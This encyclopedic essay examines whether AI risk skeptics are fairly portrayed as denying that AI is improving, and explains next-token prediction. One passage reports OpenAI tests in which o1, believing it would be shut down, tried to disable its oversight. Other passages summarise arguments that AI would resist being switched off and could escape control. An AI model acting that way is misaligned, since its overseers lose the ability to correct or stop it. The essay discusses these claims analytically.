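# Portraying AI risk skeptics as denying that AI capabilities are advancing

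## The separate claims behind the label "AI skeptic"

"AI skeptic" is a loose name for anyone who doubts something about artificial intelligence. One person who goes by it thinks chatbots are a fad, briefly impressive but not getting much better. Another expects machines as able as people, perhaps within a couple of decades, and thinks they will be safe. Both think AI will not wipe out humanity, though they disagree about how capable it will become.

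Some writers argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments and companies should take that danger seriously. A few of them say that the people who disagree with them think AI is not really improving. Whether this description is fair depends on what those people doubt. A risk skeptic is someone who thinks, for whatever reason, that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Capability denial is the narrower claim that AI systems are not becoming materially more capable, or will soon stop doing so.

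A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Human-level AI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and many writers call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) defines AGI more strictly, to cover any cognitive task. Because definitions differ, two people who expect the same machines can disagree about when AGI will come. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

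An existential risk is a threat to humanity's whole future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization. Extinction qualifies, and survival under permanent subjection might too. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power and people still run their own private lives. Someone who thinks that last world is likely and the other outcomes are very unlikely is a risk skeptic by the 2026 definition, but possibly not by Carlsmith's.

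### The chain of claims

The argument that AI could end in extinction is a chain, and it helps to number the links.

1. Current AI systems are capable.
2. They are improving, and will go on improving for some time.
3. AI, by whatever method, will reach human level or more.
4. It will get there fairly soon, in decades and not centuries.
5. Such AI will be hard to control.
6. Losing control of it could be catastrophic.

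A seventh claim, that this danger deserves attention ahead of the harm AI is already causing, often accompanies these but is about priorities rather than prediction.

Published versions divide the argument into different steps. Carlsmith, writing at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to deploy; (4) some of those in use will seek power and do huge damage, over a trillion dollars' worth in his illustration; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity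 has permanently lost power; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* makes a similar argument in four steps: people will build systems that pursue goals on their own, they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, they will make the systems competent enough to gain power, and AI will therefore end up in charge of the future.

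Neither version has a premise about how good today's systems are, so a person could think every current chatbot is worthless and still fear what some laboratory will build in 2060. Claims 1 and 2 are still fairly strong evidence for claim 3. Cappelen and colleagues cite recent gains in capability, and the talent and money going into more, when they argue against the idea that scientific obstacles will halt progress.

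Claim 4 is less essential than it looks. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see it, and he notes that the main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises in simpler terms, replaces the date with "the not-too-distant future". Timing does affect what people should do now and who counts as a skeptic. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives the next few thousand years, so someone who expects human-level AI in three centuries could be unworried about the period up to 2070 but quite pessimistic about humanity's long-term survival.

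The reasons for claim 5 have little to do with how fast AI is advancing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives two. It is difficult to specify precisely what we want an AI to do, and an AI with almost any purpose would have a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot serve that purpose once switched off. The same paper describes a separate route to extinction through accident and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a lethal pathogen, which does not require an AI to escape human control. Carlsmith finds it plausible that weaker systems will misbehave first, but does not want to rely on such warnings to get the problem fixed in time. People may notice a fault without being able to fix it, more capable systems will be better at predicting what their overseers would catch, and a firm under competitive pressure may carry on regardless.

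Many risk skeptics reject the argument at this step because they hold the controllability claim, that feasible engineering and institutions can keep very capable AI under human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to merit attention given the stakes.

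Someone who rejects any one of claims 3 to 6 is a risk skeptic, subject to the caveat about dates for claim 4. Only someone who rejects claim 1 or 2 is engaging in capability denial.

| Position | Claim rejected | Risk skeptic? | Capability denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are a fad and are not getting better | 1 and 2 | Usually | Yes |
| AI will keep improving but never match people | 3 | Yes | No |
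| Human-level AI is centuries away | 4 | For this century | No |
| Human-level AI is coming and people can control it | 5 | Yes | No |
| An AI beyond control would do only limited damage | 6 | Yes | No |
| The danger is real, but present harms come first | 7 | No | No |
| Language models will stall and another method will succeed | None | Not on this ground | No |

Carlsmith's own numbers show how far apart the fourth row and the first can be. He gave his first premise, that the systems become feasible by 2070, a probability of 65%. Given that, he put strong incentives to build them at 80%, and given both, he put the premise about the difficulty of making them safe at 40%. Those three multiply to about 21%. His total for catastrophe by 2070 was about 5%, which leaves roughly a one-in-four chance for the remaining three premises together. (In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, and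 he calls all these figures rough.)

Changing only the 40% in the 2021 figures to 2% drops the total to a quarter of one percent. A risk skeptic with these figures agrees exactly with Carlsmith's forecast of AI capabilities. Cutting the first figure from 65% to about 3% instead gives nearly the same total, but a skeptic with those figures thinks Carlsmith's capabilities forecast is far too high. Someone who hears only the total cannot tell these two skeptics apart.

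Cappelen and colleagues analyze the same structure by asking how humanity might survive, and they find four main ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable those that lack such goals. Someone who confidently expects a ban is a risk skeptic by definition, but agrees with risk-concerned writers about nearly everything else. Cappelen and colleagues want skeptics to say which of these routes they expect and defend it, which seems reasonable.

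They also argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence, which is more debatable. Humanity needs only one of the four safeguards to work. If each had a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, all four would fail less than 1% of the time, and 70% is far from extreme confidence. That result depends heavily on the safeguards being independent, though, and they themselves point out that our prospects depend on whether the safeguards share the same weaknesses.

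The last row of the table can be called language-model skepticism, the claim that language models alone will not reach human-level AI. It leaves open whether other methods will. It is easy to mistake for capability denial because both involve criticizing chatbots, but it contradicts none of the seven claims. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds this view and still expects human-level AI. A writer concerned about AI risk could hold it too, since Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan and understand power, whatever their design. In a footnote, he says that false statements from GPT-3, then a leading language model, are not the kind of early warning he has in mind.

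Carlsmith says people often think the worry depends on AI suddenly starting to improve itself and racing past human ability. He disagrees, since serious risks could also arise from gradual progress spread across many companies. So a person who finds the runaway scenario silly has not yet rejected any of the seven claims in the chain, let alone denied that AI is advancing.

### Tegmark's two questions

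Tegmark was already separating these doubts in 2017. He wrote that most of the controversy over AI that can match people at any cognitive task is about two questions: when, if ever, it will arrive, and whether it will be good for humanity. He sorted opinion by the answers. Techno-skeptics think superhuman AI is so hard to build that it will not arrive for hundreds of years. Digital utopians think it is likely this century and welcome it. Members of what he calls the beneficial-AI movement, including Tegmark himself, also think it is likely this century but believe that a good outcome will take work. Luddites expect a bad outcome and oppose AI. He observes that techno-skeptics and digital utopians both tell everyone not to worry, "but for very different reasons", and they agree on little else.

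The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Max Tegmark in December 2014 that superhuman AI would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99% sure, Brooks insisted on 100%. By contrast, Larry Page of Google did not doubt the technology's potential. Tegmark recounts that in a July 2015 argument with Elon Musk, Page maintained that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free.

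Even the techno-skeptics in Tegmark's book are not obviously capability deniers. Andrew Ng, whom Tegmark quotes comparing fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", had been chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Someone can think superhuman AI is centuries away while also thinking that AI gets better every year and working to improve it. Tegmark knew that Ng cared about AI safety, and adds that a reader who knew only the Mars quote might conclude otherwise. Ng gave priority to short-term problems because he expected superhuman AI to take longer to arrive.

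The scheme has gaps. Page wanted digital minds to be free, so an engineer who expects human-level AI and plans to keep it under tight control is not a digital utopian, and doesn't fit the other categories. The question of whether AI will be good also combines claims 5 and 6. And the scheme has no place for critics who object mainly to damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance or labor exploitation, and who may have no view on when superhuman AI will come. Still, asking two questions is much better than asking one, and the two are easily conflated. The *Superintelligence survey* from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, presents both in a single sentence as one big controversy.

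### Straw men, weak men and the other side seen from a distance

A straw man is a position that a writer attributes to opponents who do not hold it. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) argues that the fallacy has a second form. According to the summary in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008), a writer using the familiar form misrepresents an opponent's argument, while a writer using the second form chooses a relatively weak opponent to answer and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition as a whole.

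The second form is also called a weak man. It presents a position that some opponents do hold as if it were the best or the typical one. Scott Alexander's blog post *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), on Slate Star Codex, illustrates it with an atheist who condemns religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, a group that disturbs soldiers' funerals. The church does what the atheist says, but most believers have nothing to do with it.

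Suppose a researcher expects human-level AI by 2045 and trusts engineers to contain it. An article that says she thinks AI is a fad is attacking a straw man. An article that accurately quotes a columnist who does think so, refutes him, and treats the researcher as answered is attacking a weak man. A fact-checker would catch the straw man but might well approve the weak man, since every quotation is genuine.

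Alexander thinks weak men do damage because they change which example comes to mind when people think of a group, and because people who have watched a bad argument lose are more doubtful of a better one for the same conclusion. But he also says that if the Westboro Baptists are throwing bricks through your window, you are entitled to complain about them. By the same reasoning, a writer concerned about AI risk can fairly answer a well-known columnist's claim that AI has stopped improving, as long as the writer doesn't treat the columnist as representative of other skeptics.

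People can misdescribe skeptics without intending to. They tend to see members of another group as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call the outgroup homogeneity effect. Someone who works among AI-safety researchers will know colleagues who disagree about timelines, methods and whether to halt development, but may still think "the skeptics" all hold the same opinion. Carlsmith acknowledges how this could happen. The people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already, and he expects this to influence his thinking in ways he can only partly correct.

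Many skeptics also caricature people who worry about AI risk, imagining that their fears come from *The Terminator*. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of cause and effect, records four chains, from four speakers, that involve a robot uprising like the film's. It also records five chains, from four speakers, in which the danger is alien minds that humans can't understand, and others in which people lose their power to act without any robot uprising.

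## The division of critics into "AI is fake" and "AI is dangerous"

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton started a public quarrel by sorting AI's critics into two camps, those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp. His essay, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, appeared in his newsletter Platformer shortly after he attended the Curve, a Berkeley conference on AI that he found "long on existential dread". He was struck there by the gulf between people who build or study AI, who mostly think it dangerous, and outside critics on social networks and in newsletters, who in his view mostly think it fake.

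### What the two camps believe

Newton uses "AI" to mean generative AI, chiefly language models, and "real" to mean a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. That is a claim about business as much as about ability, and much of his evidence is commercial. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. Newton took the planned spending as a sign that the companies had already seen something real, though he allowed that it might never pay off. He also listed ten things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

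As evidence of the danger, Newton cited Amazon's chief security officer, who said that hostile attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers led o1 to believe it was under observation and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the oversight in 5% of cases. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, but worth pausing over.

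The "fake and sucks" camp, as he describes it, reasons like this:

1. Language models cannot become superintelligent, because they predict text and do not understand concepts as people do.
2. Making them larger, with more data and computing power, has begun to bring diminishing returns.
3. These limits are permanent, and the companies might never find a way around them.
4. Silicon Valley will therefore probably never earn back its investment.

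Newton concludes from these premises that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models will soon fade like NFTs, the digital collectibles of the cryptocurrency boom. He calls this conclusion "rarely stated".

A person can accept all four premises without denying that AI has improved. Doubting that language models can become superintelligent is skepticism about language models, and doubting that investors will get their money back is a view about business. The claim that the limits are permanent comes closest to capability denial, but it concerns only one technology. Getting from that claim to "if ever" requires a further premise, that no other method will work either, which Newton's list doesn't include. Since he says that people rarely state the conclusion, it matters a good deal whom he can cite as stating it.

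### Gary Marcus as the example

Newton's example is Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber. Directly after the line about NFTs, Newton writes that he has "come to associate" this view with Marcus, and he quotes Marcus's prediction that AI "will soon flame out". He then concedes that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Newton still holds him partly responsible, because his arguments are "extremely useful" to people who do believe it and lend them academic respectability. Much later in the essay, Newton reports that Marcus expects powerful AI to come from something other than generative AI, and quotes an email from him: "AI WILL DEFINITELY improve". Marcus added that generative AI might improve too, but probably because of something besides more data and computing power.

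Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He always says that AGI will come, just not soon, and he had told Newton so by email before Newton's essay appeared. He expects it from hybrid systems that use language models as one tool among many. He thinks language models are "wildly overrated" and already dangerous, citing deepfakes, propaganda, and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing. He would bet a lot on diminishing returns, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argues that governments should start preparing now if there is even a 5% chance that he is wrong, because the world needs a treaty on AI and treaties tend to take a decade.

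Three of Newton's four premises fairly describe the views Marcus expresses in these statements: language models alone will not reach AGI, returns are diminishing, and the companies' valuations cannot last. The premise that the field is stuck for good does not, because Marcus expects new ideas to get it moving again. Newton's conclusion is right that Marcus thinks AGI is "unlikely to arrive any time soon", but adding "if ever" makes him seem to doubt the whole enterprise when he doubts a method and a date. That addition is a straw man, and Newton kept it even though his own essay contains the material to correct it. The NFT comparison is also wrong, since Marcus expects language models to survive even if they become a cheap commodity.

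The remaining charge is that Marcus's arguments are useful to people with cruder opinions. Marcus compared this to holding Taylor Swift responsible for the murderers among her fans. A writer can reasonably ask what readers do with an argument, but to support the charge, Newton would have needed to quote people who take Marcus's criticisms of language models as proof that AI is fake, and he quotes none.

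Marcus also disputes the division itself. Newton assumes that an AI that is stupid or overrated can't be very dangerous. Marcus answers that a system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda, and that an army might choose its targets using a system that makes things up. Newton himself partly agrees. He writes in his last paragraph that both camps think AI could go very badly, which makes it unclear whom his charge of phony comfort applies to.

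In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus wrote that no skeptic had ever said there were no gains at all. The dispute, as he sees it, is over whether improvement continues at the pace of 2020 to 2022. That is a good description of his own position and too generous to the rest of the field. (His record of predicting when progress would stall is a separate matter, and a less comfortable one for him.)

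Two years on, Marcus still doubts the timetable for AGI and is still alarmed about the harm AI could do. In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). In December he told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and called for global regulation modeled on the FDA, the American agency that approves drugs, as the Turkish news site Haberler reported in *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026).

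### Riley's nine groups

If Marcus doesn't belong in the "fake and sucks" camp, other skeptics might. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, divided skeptics into nine groups, the last of which is just Marcus. For each of the other eight, he answered whether its members think AI is fake or sucks.

| Group | Some of the people Riley puts there | What they mainly doubt or object to | Fake, or sucks? |
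|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | That larger language models will learn to reason and generalize as people do | No |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | That fluent language amounts to understanding | No |
| Art and literature | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | The effect of machine imitation on human culture | No |
| Education | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Overhyped products that replace students' thinking | No |
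| Scholars of society | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane | AI as a tool of oppression in the hands of large companies | No |
| "Neo-Luddite" commentators | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model and what it does to workers | Kind of |
| Skeptics of AI doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | That AI is powerful enough to kill everyone | No |
| Technical skeptics | Simon Willison, Sean Trott | Exaggerated accounts of what the systems can do | No |
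| Gary Marcus | Himself | Fits several of the groups above | No verdict |

Riley's verdicts are "no" seven times and "kind of" once, but he is not a neutral judge. He calls himself an AI skeptic and Marcus a friend, and he warns that the list is only his own view of the movement. He didn't poll the people in the groups, although one of them, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), said in *11th December 2024* that his placement sounded right to him. Some of the verdicts are also kinder than they need to be. Riley says "no" for Gebru, Bender and Birhane because they take AI's power seriously, then adds that they expect it to "suck" for society unless people resist the companies. His single answer doesn't separate whether they think AI is fake from whether they think it sucks.

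Seven of the eight groups don't necessarily contain seven-eighths of the skeptics, and a small group with large newsletters can supply most of what a journalist reads. The commentators whom Riley calls neo-Luddites think that AI may soon be discarded as NFTs were, which is nearly the conclusion Newton attributed to Marcus. When Riley pressed Newton on the social network Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron, who belongs to that group, and *Pivot to AI*, a blog by two other members. Newton's description is roughly accurate for them, but he made a weak man argument by treating them as representative of all of AI's outside critics.

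Some critics do hold the "if ever" view. The technology newsletter Disconnect, in *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, rejected Newton's two camps as dishonest and defended Marcus against him. But it disagreed with Marcus's belief in superintelligence, and called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" of technology executives. Newton could have accurately attributed the "if ever" view to a critic like this one.

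Only one of Riley's nine groups is named for doubting that AI will kill everyone. Riley says Marcus could belong to it because he has played down that danger while stressing present harms. Most of the other groups are arguing about classrooms, copyright, labor or the nature of language, and a person can object to AI on those grounds without having an opinion about extinction. "AI skeptics" in Newton's sense and risk skeptics are therefore different but overlapping sets of people.

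### Products that fail and still do harm

David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who usually admires Newton's reporting, generalizes Marcus's point about stupid AI in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He writes that a new technology can go wrong in two ways. It can work as intended, but at such a scale that the results surprise everyone, or institutions can come to depend on it while its flaws remain. Newton's "real and dangerous" camp worries about the first, while many skeptics worry about the second.

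Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that was supposed to tell police where someone had fired a gun. The *New York Times* covered it in 2012 as a possible threat to privacy and assumed that it worked. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found it wasted New York officers' time. By Karpf's account, police departments had spent millions on a product with error rates that were always too high, and had harassed many Black people and tried to put some of them in jail. He grants that generative AI works much better than ShotSpotter. But its makers also hope to sell it to hospitals, law firms and armies, where errors are more serious.

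A critic can coherently believe that AI is both fake and dangerous, but only for some of the dangers. A faulty drone can kill people, but a system has to be highly capable to escape human control and take power. Someone who thinks AI doesn't work therefore has reason to worry about the drone but little reason to worry about a takeover.

Karpf also concedes some points to Newton. He says a search of his own posts would surely turn up statements that AI is fake and sucks. He understands the frustration with skeptics who said AI could manage text but not images, then images but not video, while refusing to admit how fast it was improving. But he doesn't think critics should be judged by their jokes when they have also written serious arguments.

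In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), the technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. objected to asking whether AI is "real", because the answer doesn't explain how the companies make money, which products they push or whom those products hurt. Newton's evidence that AI is real is mostly that many people use chatbots and that companies spend a lot on them. Ongweso is right that neither fact settles much, and Marcus would accept both. Ongweso's own complaint has little to do with capabilities, so it would still apply however much they improved.

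### Alexander's cycle

Newton also borrowed an argument from Scott Alexander that is better than the division into two camps. In June 2022, Alexander described what he called an AI hype cycle in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Someone releases an impressive new system. A critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these tasks require true intelligence, which a clever pattern-matcher lacks. Within months or years, a larger pattern-matcher does the tasks. The critics then find slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats.

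Alexander tested this on Marcus's examples. In 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had failed. When told that someone had put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24. Alexander ran nine of the failed prompts through an advanced version of GPT-3, its successor, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He then took six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and scored the newer version four and a half out of six. In case OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's examples, he also tried similar ones of his own.

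In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", arguing that the models still had no internal picture of how the world works and that anyone who tried could still make them fail. His collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, pointed out that Alexander had retried only the prompts the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one had started to get wrong. The models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so some failures would have disappeared on a second try by chance. When Davis ran the full set of questions from 2020, he found a more modest improvement, and some answers had become worse.

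The objection weakens the scores more than it weakens the cycle. Newton reports that by 2023 GPT-4 answered all of Marcus's old prompts correctly. Marcus told him that newer models often learn the published examples and miss slight variations. That is possible, but it means no list of solved examples could ever count against him. Alexander stressed that the cycle didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a critic can be right that a chatbot lacks real intelligence even if engineers fix every blunder he points out.

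The cycle fairly describes how Marcus argues. It names him and uses his own examples, and he called it "not altogether" inaccurate. It would be unfair only if read as a claim that he thinks the models aren't improving, and Alexander soon ruled out that reading. His follow-up, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, accurately says that Marcus admits each GPT has been better than the last but expects the improvement to stop before human level.

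In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. Alexander had described him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end, when Marcus had only called them evidence. Alexander's post now reads "provide evidence".

In the same exchange, Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first AGI would need no basic change of approach from today's kind of deep learning, which implies a 60% chance that it would. Marcus put the chance of such a change at 90%. On whether AGI would need the explicit symbols and rules of older AI research, Marcus said 80% and Alexander's figures implied 34%. They agreed almost completely that language models would keep improving for a while. So Alexander, who was worried about AI risk, and Marcus, the skeptic he was criticizing, both thought AGI would probably require a basic change of approach.

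*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) recounts Alexander's bet with a reader that image generators would learn to put the right objects in the right places by June 2025. He claimed victory within three months, but an independent evaluation found that he had not won. Newer systems failed again in January 2024. ChatGPT 4o finally passed shortly before the deadline, which took longer than the "year or two" Alexander had first guessed.

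Some critics have only partly revised their views of AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, discussing Alexander's post in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had been wrong. He still denied that they were on "a path toward omniscience and omnipotence".

### Whom later writers describe

Three months after Newton's essay, the journalist Max Read noticed a series of similar columns and asked whom they were answering. Nate Silver had accused the left of "smug dismissiveness" about AI, apparently on the strength of two tweets. Ezra Klein wrote in the *New York Times* that anyone who had been telling themselves AGI wasn't coming should question that, but he named nobody. Read concluded that the columnists were responding to a dismissive mood on social media and hardly at all to the serious critics. He also found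 the mood annoying, so they hadn't invented it. But a writer who criticizes a mood has nobody specific to quote, so readers can't check whether the criticism is fair.

Kelsey Piper's February 2026 column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, treats one skeptic carefully but generalizes carelessly about others. She criticizes Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic*, who wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and who kept promoting his article as an answer to predictions about jobs. This criticism is fair because she names him, quotes him and answers what he said. Later she adds that socialists are mostly convinced AI is "meaningless hype", apart from those with data-analysis jobs, and that journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful. She bases this on her own experience, and the generalization seems to reflect the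 outgroup effect. She ends, however, by saying that people can give up the idea that AI merely predicts words and still have reasons to doubt that it will transform the labor market or ever develop a will of its own.

Alexander took up the same idea that month in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He names none of his opponents but calls them "the stochastic parrot people", after a 2021 phrase for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. He addresses only one claim and says that they have many other arguments, so the post does not portray skeptics in general. The label could still mislead, because Bender and Gebru, who helped make the phrase famous, are also the people Riley describes as thinking that AI's power is significant and dangerous.

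Other writers kept to particular claims. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) answered people who took the underwhelming launch of GPT-5 as proof that AGI was not near. He quoted Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, as saying that OpenAI had overhyped a model roughly in line with the existing trend. Benjamin Todd's February 2025 post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, has a rude title, but its claim can be checked. Todd agreed with Marcus that scaling would eventually run out and said only that it clearly hadn't yet.

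Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, may have sorted the skeptics more patiently than any other writer concerned about AI risk. In July 2024, five months before Newton's essay, he published a long post called *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He responded separately to people who think human-level AI is impossible or centuries off, people who expect it only after many decades, people who think AI will stop at human level, and people who think superintelligence will be kind to us. These categories cover Marcus's views as well as those of the critics who disagree with him.

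## What it means to call a language model autocomplete

Newton's list of skeptical premises began with the point that language models predict text, which magazines and popular books have shortened to "autocomplete". The word refers to a fact about how the models work, but the conclusions people draw from that fact about what the models can do and whether they understand anything are much less certain.

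### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic task is next-token prediction: given a text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define language models by this sort of task and trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. (Their definition also covers models that fill in a missing token from the text on both sides of it.)

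Suppose the text so far is "She took an umbrella because it was". The model might produce these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| raining | 0.70 |
| starting | 0.12 |
| cloudy | 0.06 |
| hers | 0.01 |
| All other tokens together | 0.11 |

The program draws one word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Usually it will draw "raining", but this time it draws "starting". It adds that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "to" has a probability of 0.97. The program draws "to", adds it and runs the model again, and "rain" gets 0.85, "snow" 0.08 and "drizzle" 0.03. It draws "rain", then a full stop to finish the sentence. The chance of getting "starting to rain" was 0.12 × 0.97 × 0.85, or about 10%, so the same prompt will often produce a different sentence next time. "Stochastic" means random in this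 sense.

The probabilities come from training. The model's internal numbers, its parameters, start at arbitrary values, and a training program feeds the model passages that people have written. At each point the program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more likely. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability. For the model above, the penalty is about 0.36 if the real next word was "raining" and about 4.6 if it was "hers", so confident mistakes bring large penalties. *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates the same training with "Four score and", after which a model learns to expect "seven", but calls this account overly simplistic.

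Calling a language model autocomplete is fair but incomplete, and it misleads if it suggests that the model just stores common phrases. Older language models worked roughly that way, by counting short sequences of words, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues mention one for English with 1.8 trillion such sequences. A modern model has to give sensible probabilities for the next word of a long document that nobody has written before, and a table of common phrases would be of little help with that.

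### What later training adds

A model with only this training continues text, so it may not answer a question. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well reply with another quiz question, because such questions often appear in lists on the web. Companies therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate the model's answers, and developers use those evaluations to adjust the parameters again. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes this step as part of the human labor hidden behind these products.

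Another kind of training uses problems whose answers a computer can check. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write out several attempts. In one, it splits the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, gets 340 and 68, and adds them to get 408. In another, it makes a mistake and gets 398. The checker rewards the first attempt, and the training makes every token of it more likely, including the intermediate steps. After many problems, the model tends to write the kinds of steps that lead to right answers, whether or not people on the web usually write that way.

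Training with rewards changes what the model's probabilities mean. They start as estimates of what a person would have written next, but afterward they reflect what has earned rewards, so a token may be likely because it helps to solve the problem. "Autocomplete" still describes how the text appears, one token at a time, but it no longer describes everything the training selected for. In her lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) acknowledges that developers design chatbots to produce plausible continuations that are also "likely to get high scores from human raters".

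### Why predicting words sets no limit on ability

Predicting the next word can be as difficult as the subject of the text, so predicting words does not limit what a system can do, although some people reason that a program that does only this can do little. Imagine a detective novel that a model has never seen, cut off in the last chapter after "The murderer, said the inspector, was". A model that relied only on which words tend to follow "was" would spread its probability over the names of the whole cast. To put 90% on the right name, a model would normally have to connect the muddy boots in chapter two with the train timetable in chapter nine. Predicting the last line of an unfamiliar proof is similar, since the line depends on everything above it.

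The example shows what excellent prediction would require, not that any model has achieved it, though enthusiasts sometimes draw the stronger conclusion. The murderer's name is one word in perhaps 80,000, so a model can predict the novel very well overall and still be very bad at solving the crime. It might also get the name right without following the clues, for instance because novelists often make the doctor guilty. Finding out how much a particular model can do therefore requires testing it.

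In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview conducted in October 2024, an interviewer recalls explaining next-word prediction to a philosophy professor, who replied that this was more or less how he thought too, "One word after the next". People do speak one word at a time, and nobody infers from this that they can do little. Bender responded to the joke by saying that people experience form and meaning together when they use language, while a language model has only the form. Her objection is about understanding, and it doesn't tell us whether the model will correctly identify the murderer.

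### Why ability does not settle understanding

There are also good reasons to be careful about the opposite inference, that a model does so much that it must understand. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Given "You hate me", it would ask what made the user think so. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realize that the program understood nothing. Bender recounts in her encyclopedia article that he was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Bender argues that people make sense of language by imagining what the writer meant, and that they do this automatically even when there is no writer.

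High test scores can also be misleading. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two studies of BERT, a Google language model. In the first, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of comprehending arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated. It had apparently been relying on telltale words. In the second, which tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another, it relied on how many words the sentences shared, and it scored well below chance on examples designed to defeat that shortcut.

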